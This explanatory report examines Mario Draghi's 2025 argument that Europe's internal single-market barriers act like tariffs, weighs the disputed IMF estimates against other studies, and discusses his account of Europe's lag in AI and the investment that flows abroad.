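# Mario Draghi's 2025 speeches and articles on Europe's self-imposed barriers and technology

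## What did Draghi argue in early 2025?

Mario Draghi is an Italian economist who led the European Central Bank (ECB), the euro area's central bank, from 2011 to 2019 and served as prime minister of Italy in 2021 and 2022. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), asked him to write a report on how the EU could secure growth in the decades ahead, according to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*. He published it in September 2024 and concluded that the EU would fall further behind its rivals unless it reformed its economy and invested hundreds of billions of euros more. He made the same case in speeches and articles during 2025. In the best known, published in the Financial Times on 14 February 2025, he argued that the barriers European countries maintain against one another harm growth more than American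 tariffs could.

Draghi's argument concerns the single market, the 27 member states among which goods, services, capital and people can in principle move freely. Members charge each other no customs duties, but selling across a border can still be harder than selling at home because national rules, permits and standards differ. Economists call these obstacles internal barriers. To compare them with ordinary trade policy, economists estimate their tariff equivalent, the tariff rate that would reduce trade as much as the barriers do. If the tariff equivalent for a product is 45 per cent, the barriers reduce trade in it as much as a duty of 45 euros on every 100 euros' worth would, although nobody pays that duty.

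Draghi wrote at a bad time for the European economy. In her October 2024 speech *Escaping stagnation*, ECB Executive Board member Schnabel (2024) put the eurozone's average growth over the previous two years at 0.1 per cent a quarter. Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, and by mid-February he had imposed 10 per cent tariffs on China, announced 25 per cent tariffs on steel and aluminium, and signalled that tariffs on Europe would soon follow, as Ma (2025) reported for Fortune in *Europe is already sabotaging its own economy far more than U.S. tariffs*. In January the Commission had also presented its Competitiveness Compass, which adopted much of Draghi's report. Business Recorder's *After Trump tariffs, EU must urgently revamp economy* (2025) described the programme as a turn towards business after five years of heavy focus on green goals.

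### The Financial Times article

Draghi (2025) argued in *Forget the US — Europe has successfully put tariffs on itself* that Europe had caused its own predicament by failing to remove obstacles to supply and by tolerating weak demand since the 2008 financial crisis.

On supply, Draghi began with the size of the market. He cited International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that the EU's internal barriers are equivalent to tariffs of 45 per cent for manufacturing and 110 per cent for services, and added that trade between EU countries is less than half that between American states. A firm that cannot easily sell in neighbouring countries has fewer customers to spread its product development costs across. Draghi reasoned that the damage also grows without any new rule, because economic activity keeps shifting from goods towards services, where the barriers are higher.

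He then argued that the EU had held back European technology firms by letting regulation grow along with the digital services industry. His example was the cost of complying with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He concluded that Europe had been "effectively raising tariffs within its borders" and adding regulation to a sector that makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. This conclusion went further than his evidence. The 70 per cent figure covers all services, not just digital ones, and the same article includes an estimate that the cost of trading services within the EU has dropped by 11 per cent since the mid-1990s, so by that measure the barriers fell, though slowly.

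The EU's external trade barriers fell faster than its internal ones. Over the same period, the cost of importing services from outside the EU dropped by 16 per cent. Companies that could not grow easily within Europe looked for customers overseas, and European buyers found imports relatively more attractive. Between 1999 and the time of the article, trade rose from 31 to 55 per cent of GDP in the eurozone, from 34 to 37 per cent in China, and from 23 to 25 per cent in the United States. Such openness was an asset while governments everywhere were freeing trade. Once they stopped, Draghi argued, it became a vulnerability, since a foreign government could now hurt European growth by closing its own market. The 55 per cent probably overstates that exposure. Judging by its size, the figure leaves out trade between euro countries but appears to include their trade with EU members outside the euro,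 such as Poland and Sweden, and the United States cannot put tariffs on that trade.

Draghi also argued that weak demand had made Europe's problems worse. Before 2008, eurozone domestic demand as a share of GDP was near the middle of the range for advanced economies; afterwards it fell to the bottom and stayed there. Firms sold abroad what Europeans did not buy, so a high volume of trade turned into a persistent trade surplus. He said weak demand also weakens supply, because companies that expect few buyers spend less on research, and productivity then recovers poorly after each recession. He blamed the weak demand mostly on government budgets. From 2009 to 2024, the American government injected 14 trillion euros into its economy through primary deficits (deficits before interest payments), compared with 2.5 trillion in the eurozone.

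Draghi's remedy therefore also had two parts. He wanted "an unyielding drive to remove supply constraints", citing the Commission's Compass, and he wanted governments to use fiscal policy more actively, through higher productive investment. The headlines left out the second part. The Financial Times headline mentioned only the barriers and the regulation. Fortune's headline had Europe "sabotaging its own economy", although Ma reported the deficit figures further down. Proto Thema's *Draghi makes a strong intervention on the European economy* (2025), a Greek report, also led with the self-imposed tariffs. Officials were also selective. According to IEP Bocconi's *How Europe Anticipated the Trump Shock*, the EU replaced the central funding that Draghi had proposed for industrial policy with looser rules on national subsidies, and in the second half of 2025 its institutions began blaming slow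 growth on excessive regulation.

Some economists would have preferred Draghi to drop the demand half of his argument. Silicon Continent's *Focus on the micro not the macro*, a newsletter essay written in reply to an earlier lecture by Draghi in Paris, defends reform without more borrowing. Its main evidence is that Greece, Ireland, Portugal and Cyprus reformed under pressure during the euro crisis and have since outgrown the rest of the eurozone. Its cautionary example is Italy's "Superbonus", a scheme that paid 110 per cent of the cost of home energy renovations. The scheme was budgeted at 35 billion euros but cost an estimated 225 billion, because neither owners nor builders had any reason to keep costs down.

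The Italian case is a good argument for watching how governments spend, and Draghi did specify productive investment. The four reformers are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are small economies, which can grow by selling to their neighbours. The eurozone as a whole can do that only by selling to the rest of the world, which is the dependence Draghi wanted to escape. The critics have a better point about the deficit figures. In the Paris lecture, as Silicon Continent quotes it, Draghi compared 7.8 trillion euros of American primary deficits with 560 billion in the eurozone, a ratio of 14 to 1, in a passage about the years 2009 to 2019. The ratio in the Financial Times, which includes the years to 2024, is between five and six to one. European governments had borrowed heavily in the meantime, first for the pandemic and then to shield households and firms from energy prices, and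 growth was still weak. This suggests that not just any kind of spending would have been enough, but it does not refute Draghi, because an energy shock depresses growth whatever governments spend.

### The speech to the European Parliament

On 18 February Draghi addressed members of the European Parliament and of national parliaments in Brussels. The speech, Draghi (2025), in *European Parliamentary Week 2025*, was broader than the article and covered the rapid progress of artificial intelligence, energy prices, defence, and the risk that American tariffs on China would divert cheap Chinese goods to Europe. Given these challenges, he said, "we need to act more and more as if we were one state". He mainly meant coordination between governments, parliaments and the Commission. He also complained that EU legislation often takes up to 20 months and may be out of date by then.

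He also joined the two halves of his economic argument more tightly than he had in print. Removing internal barriers, he said, would make public spending more powerful. The reasoning runs through what economists call the fiscal multiplier, the amount by which output rises for each extra euro that a government spends. Suppose a government pays for a railway. Builders and suppliers receive the money as income, save part of it, pay part in tax and spend the rest, which becomes somebody else's income, and so on down the line. Whatever they spend on foreign goods drops out of the chain, because it becomes income abroad. In the simplest textbook model the multiplier is

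1 / (s + m),

where s is the share of each extra euro of income that goes into savings and taxes, and m is the share that goes on imports. If both are 0.4, a euro of spending raises output by 1.25 euros. If m falls to 0.2, the same euro raises it by about 1.67. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

Draghi argued that internal barriers keep Europe's propensity to import (m) high. They limit the size of the home market, so European firms seek growth elsewhere, while falling external tariffs make imports attractive to European buyers. As a result, the European economy is more than twice as open to trade as the American one. If the EU lowered its internal barriers, a German company that now buys from outside the EU might find a Spanish supplier instead. Demand would shift back to the European market, and a given amount of public investment would have a larger effect on the European economy.

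This holds for the EU as a whole. For Germany, a purchase from Spain is still an import, and a more integrated market could well send more of Germany's stimulus to its neighbours. A government that looks only at its own economy would then have less reason to spend. The multiplier argument works best if governments spend jointly or at least coordinate their spending, so it depends on their heeding Draghi's appeal to act as one state.

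Draghi also linked reform to public money. His 2024 report had estimated that if total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rose by just 2 per cent over ten years, the cost to governments of financing the necessary investment would fall by a third. He called 750 to 800 billion euros a year a conservative estimate of the investment needed, and noted that the Commission had no plans for new EU funds.

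Draghi's most widely quoted line came afterwards, in his replies to members. The Irish Times gave it in English as "You ask me what's best to do…I don't know, but do something." Draghi had already written a long list of proposals, and the remark followed an argument about the EU's values. Prima Pagina News' *Draghi* (2025), an Italian agency report, gives more of that argument. Draghi said the EU was created to guarantee peace, independence, security and sovereignty, and later prosperity, democracy and fairness. It had largely managed this, but the comfortable world was over, and Europeans had to ask whether they wanted to defend those values or leave, "and go where?" He said one cannot say no to everything without admitting that the EU is unable to keep up its fundamental values. He also told members that the investment would require common debt, because some countries have no room in their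 budgets even for their own goals.

He had first aimed this rebuke at national governments a year before, in nearly the same words. In February 2024, after he met the EU's economy and finance ministers, they asked him in which order to carry out reforms. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Draghi*, he answered that he did not know, but that they should please do something, since they could not spend all their time saying no.

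### Rome in March, Coimbra in May

On 18 March 2025, a month after the Brussels speech, Draghi spoke at an informal hearing in the Italian Senate before committees of both houses. It was his first return to the Italian parliament since leaving office as prime minister. His statement, published in full as *Il testo integrale del discorso di Mario Draghi in Parlamento* (Draghi, 2025), focused on energy costs, regulation and innovation, and then on defence. He was blunter about money than he had been in Brussels. He said some countries could not run much larger deficits, and he ruled out cuts to health and social spending because they would deny the solidarity that Europe was trying to protect. He called common debt "the only road". He also said that acting as one state might involve either more central decisions and spending, or governments agreeing on the basic direction and coordinating faster.

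In February Draghi had written of Europe's "tolerance" of weak demand. In a speech on 14 May in Coimbra, Portugal, *The Coimbra Call* (Draghi, 2025), he described it as a policy. After the financial and debt crises, he said, governments set out to import demand from the rest of the world. They kept budgets tight. From 2009 to 2019 the euro area's fiscal stance, adjusted for the economic cycle, averaged a surplus of 0.3 per cent, against a deficit of 3.9 per cent in the United States, and public investment suffered most. Governments also made "a deliberate effort to suppress wage growth" to keep exports cheap, which held down what Europeans could buy, and they gave up on the internal market as a source of growth. On this account, Europe's exposure to American customers resulted from deliberate policy. Draghi said "we" throughout, and he had headed the ECB for most of those years, although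 a central bank does not set budgets or labour law.

In Coimbra, Draghi also argued that lowering internal barriers would contain the inflation that more investment might otherwise cause, because supply could respond more readily when demand rose.

### Who put the tariffs on?

Draghi's headline says Europe has imposed tariffs on "itself", which obscures a disagreement about who should remove them. Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, an Italian economist and former member of the ECB's Executive Board, addressed this at the end of May in *Who's to Blame for the EU's "Internal Tariffs"?* (Bini Smaghi, 2025). He wrote that many people had applauded the article and then called on the European institutions to dismantle the barriers without asking who had built them. He argued that the 27 member states had built them.

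National governments create these barriers partly through transposition, when they turn EU directives into national law. The versions differ, often in the name of protecting local consumers or businesses, and firms must comply with each one. Governments also disregard EU law, assuming that the Commission's infringement proceedings will be slow and weak; Italy alone had 65 open. And they refuse to hand powers to the EU. Bini Smaghi's example was the national supervision of financial markets, which he called the biggest single obstacle to an integrated financial market. He listed Greece first among the countries with the highest barriers against other members, followed by Portugal, Hungary and Italy. Silicon Continent admires Greece and Portugal as reformers, so a country can evidently free up its own economy and remain hard for its neighbours to enter.

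Draghi had made much the same argument to the Italian parliament in Rome two months earlier. He said that member states often neglect to adapt their existing national rules when new EU rules arrive. Where a directive sets only a minimum standard, known as minimum harmonisation, they add further requirements that differ from country to country, a practice people in Brussels call gold-plating. He had held this view before he wrote his report. De La Feld (2024) reported in *Draghi's jab at Brussels* that in February 2024 Draghi spoke of hundreds of directives that countries apply differently or not at all.

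Bini Smaghi is right about the barriers, and Draghi agreed with him, but the Commission and the EU's legislators share the blame. Gold-plating above a directive's minimum is usually lawful, because ministers and members of the European Parliament chose to set a minimum instead of a single standard. The Commission is responsible for enforcement, and in Coimbra Draghi said that infringement proceedings had fallen by 75 per cent after 2011, which is one reason governments might expect to get away with breaking the rules. The EU's legislators also wrote the GDPR, one of the digital laws Draghi complained of, and unlike a directive it applies directly in every member state.

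Other reforms need the consent of every member state. Christine Lagarde, Draghi's successor at the ECB, said in November 2025 that common rules on value-added tax and a common base for corporate tax "remain stuck because of national vetoes" (Hannon, 2025, *Europe Must Look Inward to Drive Growth, ECB's Lagarde Says*, Wall Street Journal). In March, Draghi had told Italian legislators that the Commission had at least taken a first step by proposing to exempt companies with fewer than a thousand employees from its sustainability reporting rules, but that he knew of no initiative by member states to simplify anything. By the autumn he blamed both, criticising the "inaction" of Brussels and national capitals (The Irish Times, 2025, *EU economy falls behind global rivals due to 'complacency', warns Mario Draghi*).

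## Do Europe's internal barriers amount to a 45 per cent tariff?

The figures Draghi quoted, 45 per cent for manufacturing and 110 per cent for services, go back to the IMF's October 2024 regional outlook for Europe. In a passage reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, IMF staff estimated that trade costs within Europe in 2020 were equivalent to a tariff of 44 per cent in the average manufacturing sector, compared with 15 per cent between American states. For services, they put the equivalent at as much as 110 per cent. The following month, in *Scaling Up the Single Market to Boost Productivity*, Kammer (2024), the director of the Fund's European Department, rounded the manufacturing figure up to around 45 per cent for goods and gave an average of about 110 per cent for services.

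The IMF published the study behind these numbers on 14 February 2025, the day Draghi's article appeared. *Europe’s Productivity Weakness* (2025), by Adilbish, Cerdeiro and colleagues, is mostly about firms. It argues that Europe's leading companies suffer from small markets and a lack of market-based finance, and its young ones from a shortage of skills and risk capital. The trade estimates are one part of that argument, but they became much better known than the rest. The blogger glozematrix, in *Claims about the EU’s internal trade barriers are overblown*, quotes von der Leyen's 2025 State of the Union address, in which she gave both figures and asked her audience to think what Europe was missing.

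### How economists turn missing trade into a tariff

Unlike a customs duty, a slow permit office or an extra labelling rule has no published rate, so economists cannot simply add up Europe's internal barriers. Instead, they estimate the size of the barriers from the trade that does not happen, using a gravity model. In this model, named by analogy with Newton's law of gravity, trade between two places rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them.

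The calculation starts by comparing cross-border sales with domestic ones, for example what German buyers spend on French goods with what they spend on German goods. Head and Mayer (2021) explain in *The United States of Europe* why domestic sales are the better comparison. France and Germany might trade heavily because they have lowered their barriers to each other, or because both keep out goods from the rest of the world. Only lowering the barriers between them makes Europeans better off, and it leads French buyers to replace French goods with German ones, which a comparison with domestic sales picks up.

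German firms would sell more in Germany than in France even if there were no border, since their German customers are closer and speak the same language. The economist estimates how strongly such factors affect trade in general and removes their influence. The IMF team controlled for distance, shared borders, common language and similar legal origins, according to glozematrix. Cross-border trade is usually still lower than domestic trade after this. The remaining gap, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two, is b. The last step converts it into a tariff equivalent, t:

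t = exp(b / e) − 1

Here e is the trade elasticity, roughly the percentage by which trade falls when its cost rises by 1 per cent. Suppose e is 5, close to the median of published estimates that Head and Mayer use. A tariff equivalent of 44 per cent then means that domestic trade is about 6.2 times cross-border trade, because 1.44 to the fifth power is 6.2. For the 15 per cent between American states, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 2. Dividing 1.44 by 1.15 gives 1.25, so the barriers make a sale across a European border about 25 per cent more expensive than one across an American state line.

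This arithmetic is only illustrative. The IMF team used a separate elasticity for each industry and then averaged the results by output, so the 44 per cent does not come from a single ratio of 6.2. The result also depends heavily on the elasticity, because when buyers switch suppliers readily, a small extra cost can explain a large gap in trade. The same sixfold gap gives a tariff equivalent of 84 per cent if e is 3, but only 26 per cent if e is 8.

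### What else the figure includes

The gap b includes every reason people buy at home that the economist has not controlled for. Regulation is one, but another is home bias, a preference for local products that lowers cross-border trade even where no rule restricts it. In a passage that glozematrix quotes, the IMF study calls its assumption a strong one because it could not control for home bias, and says the estimated levels "should be seen as upper bounds". Draghi and von der Leyen both gave the figures without that qualification.

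In July, Bini Smaghi (2025) made home bias his main objection in *Europe's Internal Tariffs*. Italians drink mostly Italian wine and the French mostly French wine, so the two countries trade little wine relative to what they consume. The IMF's method counts this as a trade barrier, although Italians are free to buy French wine. He thought home bias explained some of the more startling industry figures, such as 70 per cent for food and 120 per cent for textiles.

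Taste and regulation are harder to separate than the wine example suggests. Italy once required all pasta to be pure durum wheat, and Germany once limited beer to four ingredients. The European Court of Justice struck both rules down, as Head and Mayer recount. A preference for German beer among people who grew up with little else may well be partly a legacy of the beer rule. Even so, Bini Smaghi's point holds for policy, because repealing a law today does not change what people like to drink.

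Vítor Constâncio, a former vice-president of the ECB, was harsher, calling the IMF estimates "a total exaggeration" in an IESE Business School interview, *What Europe must do to boost its competitiveness and productivity* (2025). He cited work by the economist John McCallum which, he said, found that Canadians living near the US border traded 20 times more with one another than with Americans just across it. With an elasticity of 5, the formula converts that ratio into a tariff of 82 per cent, which few people would consider a realistic measure of the barriers at that border.

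The estimates for services are the least convincing. Glozematrix, who says he is not an economist, noticed that the 110 per cent average includes about 320 per cent for accommodation and 190 per cent for real estate. Most people look for a home near their job and family, and no reform of the single market will persuade many of them to rent in another country. Trade statistics also leave out much of what European service companies do abroad. If a French bank opens a subsidiary in Madrid, its sales there do not count as cross-border trade. The ECB study *What is the untapped potential of the EU Single Market?* (Bernasconi, Cordemans et al., 2025) points out that official figures may understate integration for this reason.

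Two of Bini Smaghi's other complaints are weaker. He argued that the IMF had averaged old members with newer ones such as Poland and Romania, which would naturally face higher frictions. IMF staff do think the eastern members have more policy barriers left to remove. But in the study by Head and Mayer that he cites against the IMF, the average barrier is lower when the newer members are included. He also complained that the IMF had disclosed no dataset. Bernasconi and colleagues have since said that they used customs records for trade between countries and input-output tables, which trace sales between industries, for trade within them. His request for a lower bound as well as an upper one was reasonable.

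### Estimates from 8 to 67 per cent

Head and Mayer ran the same kind of calculation for EU countries and for American states. For the 15 countries that were members before the eastern enlargement, they estimated a tariff equivalent for goods of 19 per cent in 1997 and 13 per cent in 2017. The American figure fell from 11 to 10 per cent over the same period. The difference between the European and American figures for 2017 was not statistically significant. For all 28 members in 2017, the estimate was 8 per cent, below the American one. If these numbers are right, the EU has caught up with the United States in integrating its goods market.

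Several other teams found far higher barriers. Bernasconi and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Airaudo and colleagues of 60 per cent for goods in the euro area in 2020. Bernasconi and colleagues' own estimates for the EU were 67 per cent for goods in 2022 and about 95 per cent for services in 2023. Their estimate for manufacturing alone, 54 per cent, is the best comparison with the IMF's 44 per cent, because the 67 per cent also covers non-manufactured goods. Within manufacturing, their highest estimate was 150 per cent, for food products. They, too, describe their estimates as upper bounds. With Head and Mayer's elasticity of 5, their goods figure would have been 78 per cent.

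Head and Mayer had warned that the estimated level depends heavily on the method. Using methods and data closer to those of their older work, they found 47 per cent for the EU in 1997, and 28 per cent for the United States. One source of error is the figure the model uses for the distance goods travel inside a country. If an economist sets it too high, the model predicts too few domestic sales, and the actual sales then look like evidence of high barriers at the border. Head and Mayer also report another team's estimate of 42 per cent for 2011 to 2017. That team used shipments between European regions and did not need to guess domestic distances, so it is hard to dismiss the IMF's 44 per cent as the result of inaccurate distances.

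Comparing the EU with the United States is more informative than the EU figure alone, provided that economists estimate both in the same way, because whatever inflates both estimates equally then largely cancels out. The IMF's first comparison did not treat both in the same way, because the sample behind its 44 per cent contained only EU economies, so the 15 per cent for American states must have come from a separate calculation. Lorenzo Rotunno, who co-wrote the working paper, redid the comparison for the IMF's *Making European Reforms a Success on the Ground* (2025), with countries and American states in a single model. He found about 40 per cent within the EU and about 26 per cent within the United States, which cut the gap by more than half, mostly because the American figure rose.

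| Estimate for goods | Within the EU | Between US states | Extra cost of an EU border |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, October 2024 (2020 data) | 44% | 15% | 25% |
| IMF, November 2025 (2022 data) | 40% | 26% | 11% |
| Head and Mayer, older methods (1997) | 47% | 28% | 15% |
| Head and Mayer, 15 members (2017) | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| Head and Mayer, 28 members (2017) | 8% | 10% | −2% |

*The last column divides one plus the EU figure by one plus the American figure. The first two rows cover manufacturing, with mining added in the second.*

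Nobody can draw up such a table for services, because there are no data on services trade between American states. The 110 per cent figure therefore has no American benchmark, although Draghi's argument relies more on services than on goods.

In November 2025 Head and Mayer answered the claim directly in "No, the EU does not impose a 45% tariff on itself". Bernasconi and colleagues report that Head and Mayer's work that year used data on Facebook friendships to measure how closely people in different places are connected, and that accounting for these connections significantly reduced the estimated effect of borders. People buy from those they know, and most people know few foreigners, which the original model had counted as part of the barrier.

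Rotunno and Diego Cerdeiro, his colleague and co-author on the IMF working paper, replied in 2026 on re-exports, missing domestic sales and the American benchmark. Re-exports can make trade barriers look lower than they are. Suppose a Dutch firm imports Chinese televisions through Rotterdam and sells them on to Germany. If the statistics count this as a Dutch export, trade within the EU appears larger, although no Dutch factory made the televisions. Re-exports can also distort domestic sales, which economists often estimate by subtracting a country's exports from its production. If the exports include goods the country never produced, the estimate is too low and may even be negative, in which case it is dropped from the dataset.

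The American data are also flawed. They come from a survey of shipments that includes wholesalers, and Head and Mayer could not say whether this makes the EU look better or worse by comparison.

According to the IMF's November note, Rotunno and Cerdeiro compared results across a range of databases. With the International Trade and Production Database, they reproduced Head and Mayer's pattern, in which EU barriers are lower than American ones. With a database of shipments between European regions, they found a pattern like the IMF's. The disagreement therefore comes largely from the data, and the IMF's position has more support than Bini Smaghi allowed. But on the IMF's own later figures, a European border adds about 11 per cent to the cost of a sale compared with an American state line, which is far below 45 per cent, and some of that 11 per cent reflects buyers' tastes.

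### Do the barriers cost more than American tariffs?

Draghi's larger claim was that these barriers hurt growth more than any tariff the United States might impose. Glozematrix found this suspicious because a 44 per cent internal tariff would make Trump's 15 per cent tariff on EU goods look minor. But the two rates apply to very different amounts of trade. Goods trade between EU countries is worth over 40 per cent of EU GDP, about 16 percentage points more than the EU's goods trade with the rest of the world. Even a small cost on trade within the EU can therefore do more damage than a large one on exports to the United States.

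The damage governments could undo depends on how much of the barrier they could remove. To avoid the upper-bound problem, Bernasconi and colleagues used the Netherlands, the member with the lowest estimated costs of trading with the others, as a benchmark. If every other member matched it, barriers would fall by about 8 percentage points for goods and 9 for services, roughly as much as they fell over the past two decades. In their model of the whole economy, the reduction for goods would in the long run raise trade within the EU by 4.4 per cent and welfare, broadly what people can afford to buy, by up to 1.3 per cent. For services, trade would rise by 14.5 per cent and welfare by up to 1.8 per cent.

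The ECB's forecasters expected American tariffs and the uncertainty around them to lower euro area GDP by about 0.7 percentage points in total from 2025 to 2027. Bernasconi and colleagues calculated that lowering internal barriers by 2 per cent could make up for this loss in the long run.

These numbers support Draghi's argument, but they are not strictly comparable. The 0.7 points is a forecast of lost output in the euro area over three years, including the effect of firms delaying investment because they do not know what Trump will do next. The 1.3 and 1.8 per cent are gains for the whole EU after its economy has fully adjusted, which could take much longer. They also assume that governments carry out the reforms. The tariffs were already in force, whereas nobody has a plan for bringing the other 26 member states into line with the Netherlands.

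Using the Netherlands as the benchmark may also make the estimate too high. Bernasconi and colleagues argue that EU members have similar rules and markets, so the differences between them are more likely to reflect policy. This is less obvious for the Netherlands, which is small, has Europe's largest port and would trade heavily with its neighbours under almost any rules. Their argument is stronger for services, because the Netherlands also has relatively few restrictions on services in a separate OECD index. However, Bernasconi and colleagues call their estimate conservative, since even the most open member has barriers.

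In its November note, the IMF likewise estimated that lowering trade costs between EU countries to the American level would raise productivity by 5.7 per cent, and that closing half the gap would raise it by about 1.8 per cent. These gains depend on trade costs being higher in the EU than in the United States. If Head and Mayer are right about goods, matching the American level there would bring little or no gain, and Draghi's comparison would have to rest on services, where the evidence is weakest.

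His word "any" was also too strong, because the ECB's figure of 0.7 points is based on the tariffs its staff expected in September 2025, and an American government could set higher ones. The tariffs hurt less than many Europeans had feared. Gros and Rotondi (2025) found in *On Trump's Tariffs, Europe Got the Best Deal Available* that the effective burden on EU exports had fallen despite the headline rate of 15 per cent. The US Supreme Court later struck down most of the tariffs Trump had imposed under emergency powers, according to the Institut Jacques Delors (2026). At an event the institute described, Thierry Mayer, Head's co-author, said that American consumers had paid 96 to 97 per cent of the cost. European exporters had hardly cut their prices, so they lost mainly through lower sales.

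Draghi's ranking of the two problems is therefore plausible for the tariffs that Europe actually faced. It would hold if the removable internal barriers were equivalent to a tariff of eight or nine percentage points, even if the total were below 45 per cent.

### Can the method show that regulation is to blame?

In March 2025 Draghi told the Italian parliament that the IMF study showed that excessive and fragmented regulation helps create the barriers. The gravity estimates cannot show this, because the equation includes no measure of regulation and the tariff equivalent is the gap that remains after accounting for everything measured. To test Draghi's statement, one would have to add a measure of how much national rules differ and see whether the gap shrinks, as Head and Mayer did with Facebook friendships. Bernasconi and colleagues say that data on the barriers themselves are limited and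 often depend on expert judgement.

There is direct evidence that some barriers exist. The EU has 27 separate value-added tax regimes, for example, and studies suggest that only about 5 per cent of public contracts go to foreign firms. It is less clear how much trade they prevent. The EU adopted its Services Directive in 2006 to open national markets, but Head and Mayer found that the cost of trading services kept falling at roughly the same pace as before. Either the law changed little in practice or regulation was not the main obstacle.

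The differences between industries offer Draghi more support, but only for his complaint that Europe's rules are fragmented, not for his complaint that there are too many of them. Bini Smaghi reports that the IMF's estimate for chemicals was just 10 per cent, and Bernasconi and colleagues also found relatively low barriers in that industry, which they think may reflect common EU standards. Chemical companies are heavily regulated, but much of the regulation is the same in every member state.

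## How did he connect internal barriers with Europe's lag in AI?

Draghi linked internal barriers to Europe's lag in AI through investment. He argued that a young company that cannot easily sell across Europe looks like a poor investment to European financiers, so it takes American money and often moves to America. He applied this argument to technology firms in general, but AI was the technology he returned to most often. He described how far behind Europe was, and whether it could catch up, differently from one speech to the next.

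### Could Europe still catch up?

Draghi opened his February speech to the European Parliament, published as *The follow up to the report on Europe's competitiveness* (Draghi, 2025), with AI. He said the best models scored almost 90 per cent on tests of scientific reasoning, higher than human experts. Training costs had fallen tenfold and running costs more than twentyfold. Eight of the top ten large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were American and the other two Chinese. He said the frontier was moving away from Europe every day, but falling costs were also "an opportunity for us to catch up faster".

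Draghi named neither the test nor his sources. His description best fits GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the field score about 70 per cent on it, and OpenAI had announced a score of 87.7 per cent for its o3 model two months earlier. The cost figures look like comparisons with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap models had startled investors in January. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, while Meta had reported about 31 million for its largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh as much for its reasoning model, R1, as OpenAI did for the comparable o1. If Draghi's figures come from these comparisons, they are roughly right, but they compare one low-cost company with two expensive ones and leave out the research before the final run.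 They also give some support to his hope, since a latecomer had come close to the leaders with far less computing.

A month later, a gloomier Draghi told the Italian parliament that his 2024 report had recognised Europe's lag in large models as "probably unbridgeable" and had suggested that European industry, services and infrastructure develop uses for AI in their own sectors. He added that they had to hurry because the large models were also expanding "vertically", into particular industries.

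In *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (Draghi, 2025), a September speech marking a year since his report, he gave a new count, saying that the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks.) The numbers match those in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, except that Stanford counts models its sources consider notable, whatever their size, and attributes the three to Europe as a whole. Such a count indicates where most of the work happens, but it is a poor measure of the gap between the best models because an excellent model counts the same as one that hardly anybody uses.

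In the same speech he described industrial AI as Europe's opportunity. European firms held more than half of the world market for industrial automation, and he considered applications in particular sectors "even more critical than raw supercomputing power". But only around 10 per cent of manufacturers had used AI the year before, and he saw minimal progress on industrial AI built on European intellectual property.

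Draghi's September position follows from his March one. His February remarks are harder to reconcile with them, because he spoke of catching up right after counting language models, and asked for investment to help Europe's leading firms do it. Perhaps he was thinking of two kinds of competition, one in building models and one in using them. Cheaper models clearly help Europe compete in using them. In building them, they also help the leaders, who can put the savings into training larger models. Falling back on industrial AI also has a weakness that Draghi pointed to in March. If the large developers move into particular industries, a European maker of factory software may have to compete with the company that supplies its model.

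He also gave differing accounts of how much European firms already use AI. In his August speech in Rimini, *How Do We Change Our Continent's Trajectory?* (Draghi, 2025), he said that they were adopting advanced digital technologies, including AI, at a rate comparable to that of the United States. Three weeks later he added that they started from a lower base, and that only 13 to 21 per cent of small and medium-sized firms used AI. Both statements can be true, since firms in two places may adopt a technology equally fast even if far more firms in one place already use it.

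### From a divided market to an American investor

Draghi explained this connection most fully in March. He thought the common explanation for Europe's weak record in innovation, a lack of finance, was partly mistaken. He said a new project usually starts to interest investors when it can grow beyond its home country, which is hard in Europe because the market for services is so divided. An American investor can then offer the founders both money and a way into the American market, so the company leaves and European savings follow it. In February he had put those savings at more than 300 billion euros a year, and in March he gave 500 billion for 2024 alone.

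Suppose a software company earns 2 million euros a year at home and could earn as much in each of five neighbouring countries, but meeting each country's rules costs it 1.5 million a year. Expanding to all five adds only 2.5 million, for a total of 4.5 million. If an American market as large as the five together costs 1.5 million a year to serve, expanding there instead adds 8.5 million, for a total of 10.5 million. Because the company pays the cost of entry once instead of five times, it is worth more to an investor who can take it to America.

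According to Draghi's 2024 report, 147 unicorns (start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) were founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021, and 40 of them had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Losing more than a quarter of them is serious, but the count doesn't show why they left. A founder might move for customers, investors or engineers, or because an American stock exchange values software companies more highly. The count also leaves out companies that stayed small, which the barriers should hurt most.

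Internal barriers explain Europe's slow start in applied AI better than they explain its three models against America's 40. A firm that sells diagnostic software to hospitals has to deal with national health systems one at a time. A firm that builds a large language model can sell access to it over the internet from a single office, and its main difficulty is paying for an enormous amount of computing before it has any revenue. American developers face the same divisions when they sell in Europe, although they already have a large home market.

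For large models, computing power and the capital to buy it seem more important. In *Speech at the ceremony to award the International Charlemagne Prize* (Draghi, 2026), given in Aachen in May 2026, he said the United States was on course to spend about five times as much as Europe on building data centres by 2030. Energy prices matter less than they may appear to. Power made up as much as 40 per cent of a data centre's operating costs, according to the September speech, and European industry paid more than twice the American price for it. Halving the price would therefore cut operating costs by at most a fifth, and those costs do not include the chips.

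Draghi treated weak finance mainly as a result of the divided market. In February he named another cause, which was that most European countries rely on bank lending, which generally does not suit innovation. A start-up with no property to pledge is a poor candidate for a bank loan, whatever the size of its market. At least one recent investment also did not fit his account. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, invested in the French AI developer Mistral in 2025, and Draghi called this a promising signal. However, ASML is an unusual investor because it is a large industrial company with its own reasons for wanting a European supplier. Draghi said less about talent. In February he spoke of a "brain drain" across the Atlantic and thought that Europe's tradition of academic freedom could help to reverse it.

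### What he wanted Europe to do

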